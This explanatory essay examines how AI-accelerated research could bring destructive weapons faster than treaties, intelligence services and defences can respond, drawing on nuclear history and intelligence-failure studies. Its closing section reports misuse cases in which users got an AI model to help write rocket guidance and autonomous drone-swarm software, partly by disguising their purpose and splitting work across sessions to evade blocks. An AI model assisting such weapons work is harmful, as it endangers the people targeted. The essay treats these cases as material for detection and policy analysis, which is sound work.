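# Destructive technologies that arrive faster than arms control and defences can adapt

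## Weapons, agreements and defences that develop at different speeds

When a new weapon appears, states' intelligence services try to learn what it does, their diplomats may negotiate a limit on it, and their engineers and doctors look for a defence. This often takes years. Building the weapon has usually taken years too, but AI could change that. If AI systems come to do much of the world's scientific research, new weapons capable of killing on a large scale might appear in quick succession while treaties and many defences still take about as long as they do now.

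### A century of technology in a decade

This version of the claim comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies how societies could prepare for very capable AI. They argue that AI that could replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less.

To show what that would be like, they replay history from 1925 at ten times the speed. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real deliberations, later wrote that the United States would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if it had been forced to decide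 within 24 hours.

"Compressed progress" is a convenient name for change that would once have taken decades but happens in a few years because AI does much of the research. If everything ran ten times faster, the same events would simply happen sooner, but people, terms of office and legislative calendars do not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer an equivalent picture in which technology advances at its normal rate but every person is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

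They base this expectation on a comparison of growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In early 2025 they estimated that the research work AI systems could do was growing at least 25-fold a year, through better models, cheaper running costs and more chips. By their model, a century of progress in a decade needs total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. The model allows for discoveries getting harder to make and for researchers duplicating one another's work. It leaves out laboratories, which they concede matters because some experiments have to run one after another, drug trials take time and equipment costs money. To cover these limits, they raise the required growth in AI effort another tenfold, and they still judge a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. They expect the progress to be uneven, with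 mathematics, computer science and computational biology far ahead of drug development or high-energy physics.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list new weapons that a burst of research would bring, including engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized armed drones, nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's, and machines that build objects molecule by molecule. They think the yearly risk of a global catastrophe would rise significantly and stay high for many years. They also expect the same research to produce defences, and want governments to speed up that work. They leave open whether fast progress is worse than slow progress. MacAskill, a philosopher, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he personally expects the pace to be too fast and would slow it down, but that someone who welcomed the speed would face the same problems.

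### Four processes and their timing

Whether a weapon outruns the response to it depends on how long four things take:

- **Development**: someone turns an idea into a weapon that works and that an army, or a small group, can actually use.
- **Detection**: others learn that the weapon exists or is on its way.
- **Agreement**: states negotiate a limit and settle on verification, meaning the ways in which each party checks that the others keep it.
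- **Defence**: someone invents a countermeasure, produces enough of it and gets it to the places that need it.

A government cannot negotiate over a weapon it has not noticed, and it usually cannot defend against one either, although some general defences, such as clean indoor air, would work against a germ that nobody has identified. Governments can pursue agreements and defences at the same time, and sometimes one of them is enough. The "response delay" is the time from a weapon's arrival to a working limit on it, or to a working defence against it, and the two delays may differ greatly for the same weapon.

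Rivals get a head start when they detect a programme years before its first weapon. Faster development shortens that head start and can produce the next weapon before anyone has dealt with the last, even though it does not make a treaty take longer to write.

### What arms control limits

Arms control is any agreed limit, formal or tacit, on developing, producing, holding, spreading or using a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort these limits by the stage of a weapon's life they apply to. They treat development and production together because a ban normally covers both. Separating the two helps when timing is the issue, because a state can develop a weapon until it is almost ready and never produce it.

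| Stage | What the parties agree | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to technology | To keep the underlying technology from spreading | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Development | Not to design or test the weapon | The Biological Weapons Convention |
| Production | Not to make or stockpile it | The treaty banning anti-personnel land mines |
| Numbers | To hold no more than a fixed quantity | New START, between the United States and Russia |
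| Use | Not to use it in war, or only in certain ways | The ban on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot find in the body |

Many treaties act at several stages. The land-mine treaty, for example, bans development, production and use. Arms control also does not need a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth count customary law, non-binding instruments and unspoken mutual restraint as arms control, provided that states actually hold back.

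Agreements can also lapse, as New START did on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear weapons each, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. That month, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* found no legally binding limit left on either arsenal and no active negotiations on a new one, though the Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking.

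### Countermeasures and the offence-defence balance

A countermeasure is anything that prevents or reduces the harm a weapon does, such as a vaccine, a software patch or a missile that shoots down another missile. Even an effective countermeasure is of limited use if it costs far more than the attack. The offence-defence balance is the amount a defender must spend to stop what an attacker can do with a given outlay. If an attacker buys a million dollars' worth of drones and the defender needs ten million dollars' worth of interceptors to stop them, the balance favours offence.

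In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use the phrase slightly differently, to mean whether attackers or defenders benefit more from a given capability. This meaning suits dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. A program that finds software flaws helps both the people who exploit them and the people who fix them, so what matters is which group it helps more. Limits on dual-use technology are also burdensome, because they affect everyone who wants it for something harmless.

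### More power, more owners, more reason to strike

New technology can raise the danger even when it makes no weapon more destructive. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish growth in a weapon's destructive power from growth in the chance that somebody uses it. That chance can grow because more people hold the weapon or, separately, because those who already hold it have stronger reasons to fire first.

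Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technology that increased destructive power. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the explosive power of the world's arsenals rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. A far larger, automated industrial base could multiply that power again.

Cheaper gene synthesis lowers the skill and money needed to engineer a pathogen, so many more people might become able to make the worst possible pathogen, even if it is no more harmful than before. Threats of retaliation somewhat deter a government with cities to lose, but they probably have less effect on a small group in hiding.

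Incentives to start a war can change even without a new weapon. A nuclear-armed state with an effective missile shield could attack without fearing retaliation, so a rival that saw the shield coming might strike before it was finished. Better defence therefore does not always reduce the danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention the "Thucydides' Trap", the idea that a leading power may feel pressure to go to war while it is still ahead of a rising one. Explosive economic growth could create that pressure quickly.

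A limit suited to one of these dangers may do nothing about another. For example, controls on access slow the spread of a weapon to new owners but do not change how much the existing owners fear each other.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

People have long complained that civilian rules lag behind technology, a lag that writers on regulation call the "pacing problem". A new technology may fall under rules written for its predecessors or under no rules at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse think digital technology already outpaces both regulation and social norms, and that compressing progress into a shorter period would make the problem ten times as intense.

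David Collingridge described a related difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this later difficulty to groups that form around a technology and want it to continue. For a weapon, these would include the units that train with it, the firms that make it and the allies who rely on it.

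The Collingridge dilemma differs from the pacing problem, although the Technology Liberation Front, a technology-policy blog, treats it as more or less a restatement. Faster lawmaking would solve the pacing problem, but a parliament that could pass a law overnight would still not know, early on, what to put in it. Preventive arms control, which states agree on before a weapon is fielded or widely used, faces the same difficulty because negotiators must describe and give up something whose effects nobody has yet seen.

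It is not entirely clear how compressed progress would alter the dilemma. The early period, when change is easy, might last months instead of years. But a technology becomes entrenched partly because people build habits and careers around it, and they would still do that at their usual speed.

Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. He wanted decision-makers to keep looking for mistakes, prefer choices they could reverse, keep several technical options open, and favour many small installations over a few huge ones that would be too expensive to abandon. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

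### Why weapons might stay slow and defences might speed up

Critics doubt both that destructive technologies arrive quickly and that arms control and defences adapt slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) sets out the general case against the first point. It distinguishes new AI methods from the products that firms build with them, and both from the slower process of people changing how they work. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. Electricity, for example, barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines.

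Narayanan and Kapoor's other comparison, between a chess program and self-driving cars, is more relevant to weapons. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because a crash does more harm than a lost game. Weapons also need testing in the physical world. However, Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own, so applying the comparison to weapons extends their argument.

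The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the most expensive American weapons programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and that this time is rising. The Pentagon has a faster route that is supposed to take five years. Of 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies, and some finished without producing anything the forces could field.

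That record fits the critics' view, with two qualifications. Faster research would not fix late decisions or over-optimistic schedules, which are organisational problems, but it might help with immature technology. The 12-year figure also describes the most expensive purchases of the world's largest military, and a small group writing malicious software has no such process to go through.

The other half of the objection concerns defence. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to help defenders as fuzzers have. Fuzzers are programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download one, yet they are used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than intruders do. In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan argue, an attacker needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill as well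 as information, and each of those requirements is a point where a check can be added, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

They also concede that an attacker does not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, so the gradual diffusion they predict for the economy does not protect against misuse. They expect a rough transition for hospitals, schools and power grids with weak defences.

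MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI will help with the response, and they advise leaving some problems to later, better systems. But they argue that some dangerous technologies may arrive before the AI that could counter them, and that new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, which even superintelligent AI would not necessarily speed up.

Kapoor and Narayanan have a similar worry. They favour resilience as a defence, meaning the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they call the American government's record on it so far underwhelming.

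## How faster research shortens the path to a new weapon

Before an army can use a new weapon, people have to think of it, design it, test it, manufacture it and train others to use it. AI can help at every stage, but far more at some than at others, and the slow stages limit how much AI can shorten the whole process.

### From idea to fielded weapon

AI should speed up having ideas and turning them into designs the most, because this is mostly mental work. A model can search the literature, propose a mechanism, write the control software and simulate thousands of variants overnight.

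Faster research can shorten testing only so much, because some of the work is physical. Simulation weeds out bad designs before anyone builds them, and careful planning gets more information out of each experiment. But missiles still need flight tests, and bacteria still take time to grow.

Producing a weapon takes buildings, machine tools, raw materials and electricity. AI can improve the plans for a factory, but until robots can do the building, the work still depends on construction crews and suppliers. Some weapons need almost no production. Malicious software, for example, can be copied at almost no cost.

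Training and fielding depend on people and organisations. Crews have to practise, and commanders have to learn what the weapon is good for, often through early mistakes. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, would need fewer trained operators, but officers would still have to decide when to trust it.

### The atomic bomb, stage by stage

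The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows how long these stages can take even with enormous funding and top priority. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that neutrons split uranium atoms. The United States tested the first bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, six years and seven months later.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
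| --- | --- | --- |
| From the discovery of fission to President Roosevelt's approval of a major effort to find out whether a bomb was possible | December 1938 to October 1941 | 34 |
| Choosing production methods, including the first controlled chain reaction | October 1941 to February 1943 | 16 |
| Building the plants and producing uranium and plutonium | February 1943 to July 1945 | 29 |
| Designing the bombs at Los Alamos | April 1943 to July 1945 | 27, alongside production |
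| Training the bomber unit | December 1944 to August 1945 | 8, mostly alongside production |

The first three rows are consecutive and cover all 79 months. Production dominated the later years. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for more than four-fifths of the project's spending, while Los Alamos accounted for about 4%.

Some of the first 34 months were spent waiting, which faster research would not have shortened. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need as little as a kilogram of pure uranium-235, and by July 1941 a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible. But Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, locked the British papers in his safe without showing them to the other members.

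The designers also had to wait for the plants to produce material. In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos measured plutonium from a reactor at Oak Ridge and found that too many of its atoms split spontaneously. The laboratory had planned a simple design that fired one piece of plutonium into another, but it would have fizzled. The physicists switched to a much harder design that squeezed the plutonium with explosives, which they tested in July 1945. Even if they had thought faster, they would still have needed the reactor to make the sample.

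### Adding up the stages

The total development time is the sum of each stage's normal length divided by its speed-up:

T = Σ (t_i / s_i)

Here t_i is the normal length of stage i, and s_i is how many times faster it now runs. A stage that AI does not affect has s_i = 1.

Suppose a weapon normally takes four years to design, three to test and three to produce. AI makes design ten times faster and testing twice as fast, but doesn't speed up production. The total falls from 10 years to 4/10 + 3/2 + 3 = 4.9 years. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a tenfold speed-up in design can mean roughly a twofold speed-up overall. Even instant design would save only another 0.4 years, whereas doubling the speed of production would save 1.5. Computer engineers call this effect Amdahl's law.

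For the Manhattan Project, a tenfold speed-up of everything before February 1943 would have cut 50 months to 5. With the 29 months of construction and production unchanged, the first test would have come after 34 months instead of 79. This estimate is generous because it also shortens delays that research didn't cause, such as the time papers sat in Briggs's safe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a replay of history in which everything runs ten times faster, including the construction of the plants.

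The same speed-ups would shorten development more for a software weapon. If it needed a year of design, six months of testing and no production, development would take a little over four months instead of 18.

The formula assumes that each stage starts when the one before it ends. If stages overlap, as production and design did in the Manhattan Project, only the longest chain of dependent steps determines the total time.

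### How a backlog of uncontrolled weapons builds up

Under Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, the average number of things present at once equals their arrival rate times their average stay. If 30 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays ten minutes, the shop holds five customers on average.

The average number of uncontrolled weapon types equals the rate at which new types arrive multiplied by the response delay, which is the time until a working limit or a working defence exists, whichever comes first. If one new type arrives per decade and the delay is 25 years, the average is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 uncontrolled types. At ten times the arrival rate, the average would rise to 25, and keeping it at 2.5 would require cutting the delay to 2.5 years. These figures are illustrative, and actual delays have varied greatly from treaty to treaty.

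Faster design alone would roughly double the rate at which new weapons arrive, not multiply it by ten. If a state always has one weapon programme running, and each takes ten years, it produces one new type a decade. Cutting each programme to 4.9 years, as in the example above, raises that to about two. If controls arrive 25 years after each weapon, about five types are then uncontrolled at any time. To produce ten types a decade, the state would have to run about five of these shorter programmes at once. Cheap AI research might make that affordable, at least for the design work.

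The law also describes long-run averages when arrivals and delays stay roughly constant, whereas compressed progress would be a burst, perhaps a decade long. If every type took exactly 25 years to control, the backlog ten years after the jump in arrivals would be 11 or 12, and it would reach 25 only after 25 years.

Some weapons may never come under control, in which case the backlog would never level off. If one new type arrived each year and one in five stayed uncontrolled for good, those permanent cases would add one type to the backlog every five years. The number of types also does not measure danger, since one engineered pandemic could do more harm than twenty new kinds of missile.

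The delay might lengthen if the same diplomats and laboratories had to deal with ten weapons at once, or shorten if one general defence worked against several of them. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) worry that governments in a hurry would adopt overly broad or unenforceable restrictions, which would not count as working limits. But they also think that rapid progress could spur policymakers to act, and that AI forecasting could help institutions adapt.

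### How much AI speeds up research so far

Most of the evidence on actual speed-ups comes from AI companies studying their own research. AI research is a favourable case for speed-ups because nearly all of the work is software, although shortages of computing power could still hold it back (Chan et al.).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) examines how coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own, affect the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs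 to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the agents may have improved less than these figures suggest.

Completing tasks is also different from speeding up a whole project. In interviews for the study, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They attributed the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra to people, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

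*Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration". The stage formula would predict this if the remaining parts still ran at their old speed.

Anthropic's overall progress appears to have sped up. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had staff working inside the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

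METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR concluded that it had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning, even though bottlenecks are the most important factor for weapons.

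So AI research at one leading company may be going about twice as fast as before, in a field with almost no physical production. None of these studies measured weapons research. If weapons design has sped up by a similar amount, that is well short of the tenfold speed-up in the example. But the OpenAI figures roughly doubled in seven months, so the example could soon be an underestimate.

As AI shortens the early stages of research, testing and checking take up a larger share of the total time. Even mathematics, which is done without a laboratory, needs checking. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

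### Laboratories, factories and the industrial explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to doubt that physical experiments will hold research back. They argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so other fields could make up for a standstill in medicine. Where experiments do limit progress, AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most useful ones and analysing the results. AI could also reanalyse existing data and replace some experiments with simulations, for example in synthetic biology and materials science. Companies would also have strong reasons to run more experiments, with people doing the manual work until robots could take over.

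The reply about averages is weaker for weapons than for progress in general, because developing a particular weapon requires completing every stage. A breakthrough in mathematics does not make up for a missing uranium plant. This suggests that the first weapons to arrive would be those whose stages all lie in fast-moving fields.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion", in which industry grows by reproducing itself. Machines now need human workers, so adding more machines without more workers eventually brings little extra output. If AI and dextrous robots could do almost all skilled work, robots could extract materials, assemble more robots and build more factories and power stations. Based on how fast manufacturers now build factories and robots, they think output could double every few years or even every few months. Energy supply would not soon limit this growth, since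 humanity uses energy equivalent to only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

In the worked example, a tenfold speed-up in production would cut that stage from three years to 0.3 and the total from 4.9 years to 2.2. But the speed-up would take time to arrive. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They expect a fairly gradual start because people would have to help build the first good robots. Until production speeds up, AI-designed weapons would have to come from factories much like today's.

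Procurement might stay slow even with automated factories. The most expensive American weapons programmes take more than 12 years on average, and automation would not resolve disagreements about what a weapon should do. But the Manhattan Project shows that a frightened government can skip many of the usual steps. Its managers began building full-scale plants before anyone had proved the processes at that scale, and they paid for several ways of making bomb material at once because they did not know which would work.

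Slow factories delay weapons that need large amounts of special material, such as nuclear warheads, much more than they delay malicious software or a pathogen, which makes its own copies. Defenders against a pathogen may even have the harder production problem, because a vaccine needs human trials and then factories that can make billions of doses.

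## How new weapons programmes are detected or missed

The slow stages of building a weapon are often the ones other countries can see. A uranium plant needs power lines, trainloads of ore and thousands of workers, which are harder to hide than a design team in an office. Even so, intelligence services have missed large programmes that ran for years and have reported others that did not exist.

### Strategic technological surprise

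A strategic technological surprise happens when a rival has a new capability that changes the balance of power and a government did not foresee it in time to prepare. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, defines the term more broadly to include any technological development that unexpectedly overturns a government's planning assumptions and forces a major response, even if no rival intended it.

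The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of US Army research, distinguishes four kinds of surprise: a scientific breakthrough, secret work that becomes known, faster progress than expected, and a new use for existing equipment. Ukraine's use of small drones to attack Russian bombers in 2025 was an example of the last kind. Breakthroughs are rare. In most well-known cases, other governments knew the weapon was possible but were wrong about who was building it or how soon it would be ready.

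### Where warnings fail

For a warning to work, someone has to collect signs of a programme, interpret them correctly and convince the people in charge, who then have to act. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that one of these steps can go well and another badly, so a warning should not be classed simply as a success or a failure.

Intelligence collection fails when a rival hides its work or when nobody looks in the right place. But more information does not guarantee a better warning, as the historian Roberta Wohlstetter showed in her 1962 study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes her study: "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy."

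The difficulty was interpreting the signals. According to Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor*, the useful ones were buried in "noise", meaning signals that pointed to a Japanese move south or into Siberia. The information was split among agencies, and secrecy rules kept some of it from people who needed it. The book's foreword blames a "poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for familiar dangers instead of likely ones.

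In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued that major intelligence failures come mainly from the psychology of decision-makers, who often dismiss correct estimates. In *Surprise Attack*, his later study of mid-twentieth-century wars, he concluded that the victims had usually received warnings but that their political leaders had not believed them.

Michael Handel, a strategist at the US Naval War College, offered one reason for this disbelief: the riskier a plan is, the less the victim expects it, which makes it less risky. *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) applies this paradox to the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the plan at least a year beforehand, but officers thought it was far beyond what Hamas could do. Handel's paradox concerns attacks, but similar disbelief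 could also lead analysts to miss a weapons programme that seems too reckless or too strange for a government to attempt.

Leaders who believe a warning may still wait for certainty before they act. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that military plans should not depend on a clear warning. But acting early can damage a commander's credibility if no attack follows. Betts notes that Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. Because the chief of staff had been wrong in May, he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers.

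Studies of famous surprises probably make warnings look less effective than they are, because if a warning leads a country to prepare and the attacker then gives up, the warning looks like a mistake.

### Four programmes and what outsiders believed

The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate as its analysts did more work. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces them from October 1946, when the agency expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb. Analysts were still forecasting mid-1953 three days before President Truman announced the test that September, according to the National Security Archive.

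They had evidence of a faster programme. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was sending very pure calcium to the Soviet Union. Such calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Each month's shipment was enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal.

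The analysts noticed that this did not fit their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves, which came from pre-war geological surveys. They trusted the surveys and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly. But the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that the CIA did not know about. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, may have been unused to relying on reports from informants. The agency also paid the subject little attention. None of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

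The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 shocked the American public and many politicians despite earlier warnings. Soviet scientists had announced that they planned to launch a satellite, and an American intelligence estimate that March said they could do so that year. Langan Riekhof and Lin explain that Americans had thought a satellite was possible but had not expected a supposedly backward country to be first. The launch also showed that Soviet rockets were powerful enough to carry a warhead to the United States. Four months later, the American government founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which funds research meant to prevent such surprises.

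The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for about 15 years. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to develop the weapons that the treaty banned. Western governments suspected cheating, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

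Iraq hid a uranium enrichment programme while international inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites it had declared. Western analysts were watching mainly for purchases of parts for gas centrifuges, the modern way to enrich uranium. Iraq was also building calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned as inefficient. The method was publicly known, but few people had expected anyone to use it again. After the 1991 Gulf War, a defector described the work. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, and in July Iraq admitted to the programme.

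### The missile gap and Iraq's missing weapons

Sputnik helped lead American intelligence to overestimate the Soviet missile programme. In August 1958 it estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the resulting "missile gap". In August 1960, an American spy satellite returned its first photographs of Soviet territory. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the United States was ahead.

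The second false alarm concerned Iraq. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had continued his programmes for weapons of mass destruction. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, the agencies reached this judgment because he had used such weapons before, deceived inspectors and repeatedly obstructed them. After the invasion in March 2003, American forces found no evidence of the programmes.

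Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq's obstruction of inspectors was weak evidence of a weapons programme, because Saddam might have obstructed them to protect other secrets or to keep his neighbours unsure of what he had. Most US intelligence agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for centrifuges, while experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for rockets. Iraq's programme had turned out to be larger than expected in 1991, which probably made it harder to argue that there was nothing to find this time.

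### Why a positive sign usually means little

These errors are partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose 1% of suspect sites hold a real weapons programme. An indicator, such as an unusual purchase, shows up at 90% of the real ones and also at 5% of the innocent ones. For 10,000 sites, the results would be:

| | Indicator present | Indicator absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real programme | 90 | 10 | 100 |
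| Innocent site | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 sites with the indicator have a real programme, or about 15%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(programme | sign) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.154

Reducing false alarms makes a positive result more reliable by far more than catching the last few real programmes does. The share of flagged sites that have real programmes would rise only to 17% if the indicator caught every real programme, but to 48% if it instead gave false alarms at 1% of innocent sites.

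A second indicator that was equally good and independent of the first would raise the probability from 15% to 77%. But indicators are often not independent. Two reports may come from the same informant, and one deception can fool several sensors. The case against Iraq in 2002 looked stronger than it was partly because many pieces of evidence rested on the same assumption, that Saddam was hiding weapons.

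A 15% chance that a weapons programme is real can still justify action. If a response costs C and would prevent a loss L, it is worthwhile when that probability exceeds C/L. At 15%, the loss has to be more than about 6.7 times the cost. An inspection or a closer look by satellite would easily meet that threshold for a nuclear programme, but an invasion might not. Analysts also have to decide when to warn, and *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats this as a choice between raising the alarm now and waiting for more evidence while the situation changes.

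### Weapons research with fewer people and less time

Much of the evidence about the Soviet bomb came from people. German scientists working in the Soviet Union wrote home using the same Moscow post office box, and a physicist fled to West Berlin after a job interview at a uranium plant. Defectors later exposed Biopreparat and helped expose Iraq's calutrons. If AI did most of the research, a programme would have fewer people who could reveal it, and its computers might look like those in any other data centre.

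A new weapons programme would mainly be hidden at the design stage. Even then, a nuclear programme would need special materials and large plants, which satellites and customs officers could notice. Malicious software needs neither, and a biological weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory.

Faster programmes also leave less time to interpret the evidence. The first report about the calcium came 32 months before the Soviet test. If everything in the Soviet programme had run ten times faster, the test would have come in March 1947, just over three months after that report. The CIA's source provided the shipping records that confirmed the nuclear connection only in the middle of that year. Faster design alone would have saved the Soviets much less time, because they still had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

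Companies also have the most capable AI systems before anyone else can test them. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that automated research could speed up AI progress with little notice, while much of the best information about it stays inside the companies. Even public information may not reach policymakers. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the 2025 release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, who had been reading the company's papers.

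Evidence can also be hard to interpret. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see today's use of AI in AI research as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see people using ordinary tools. Experts could take a long time to agree, which would delay any government that waits for them.

### What AI companies can see

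AI also creates new evidence, because someone who uses a company's model to design a weapon sends the work through that company's computers, where staff may notice it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes six groups whose work involved conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. It ran separate copies of the model at the same time to write the code, do research and check the code. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. In Russia, a team that was probably freelance developed software for a swarm of armed drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. A Chinese user built software for planning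 attacks on air defences and, partway through the project, changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

Investigators once had to reconstruct weapons development from recovered weapons and public records. Anthropic could see some of this work while it was under way, before there was much for a satellite to photograph. Its reports are therefore most useful for this early stage, which AI would otherwise hide.

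They also have large gaps. Anthropic blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests but not all, because the group disguised its purpose and split the work between sessions. By the time the company banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. The Chinese user was already running another model on an internal network. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing how it is used.

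Biological research is harder to judge because the same experiment may help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic gives five examples but does not claim the scientists meant harm. It compares the problem with Biopreparat, where most researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Even their honest descriptions would therefore have misled an investigator. In a 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

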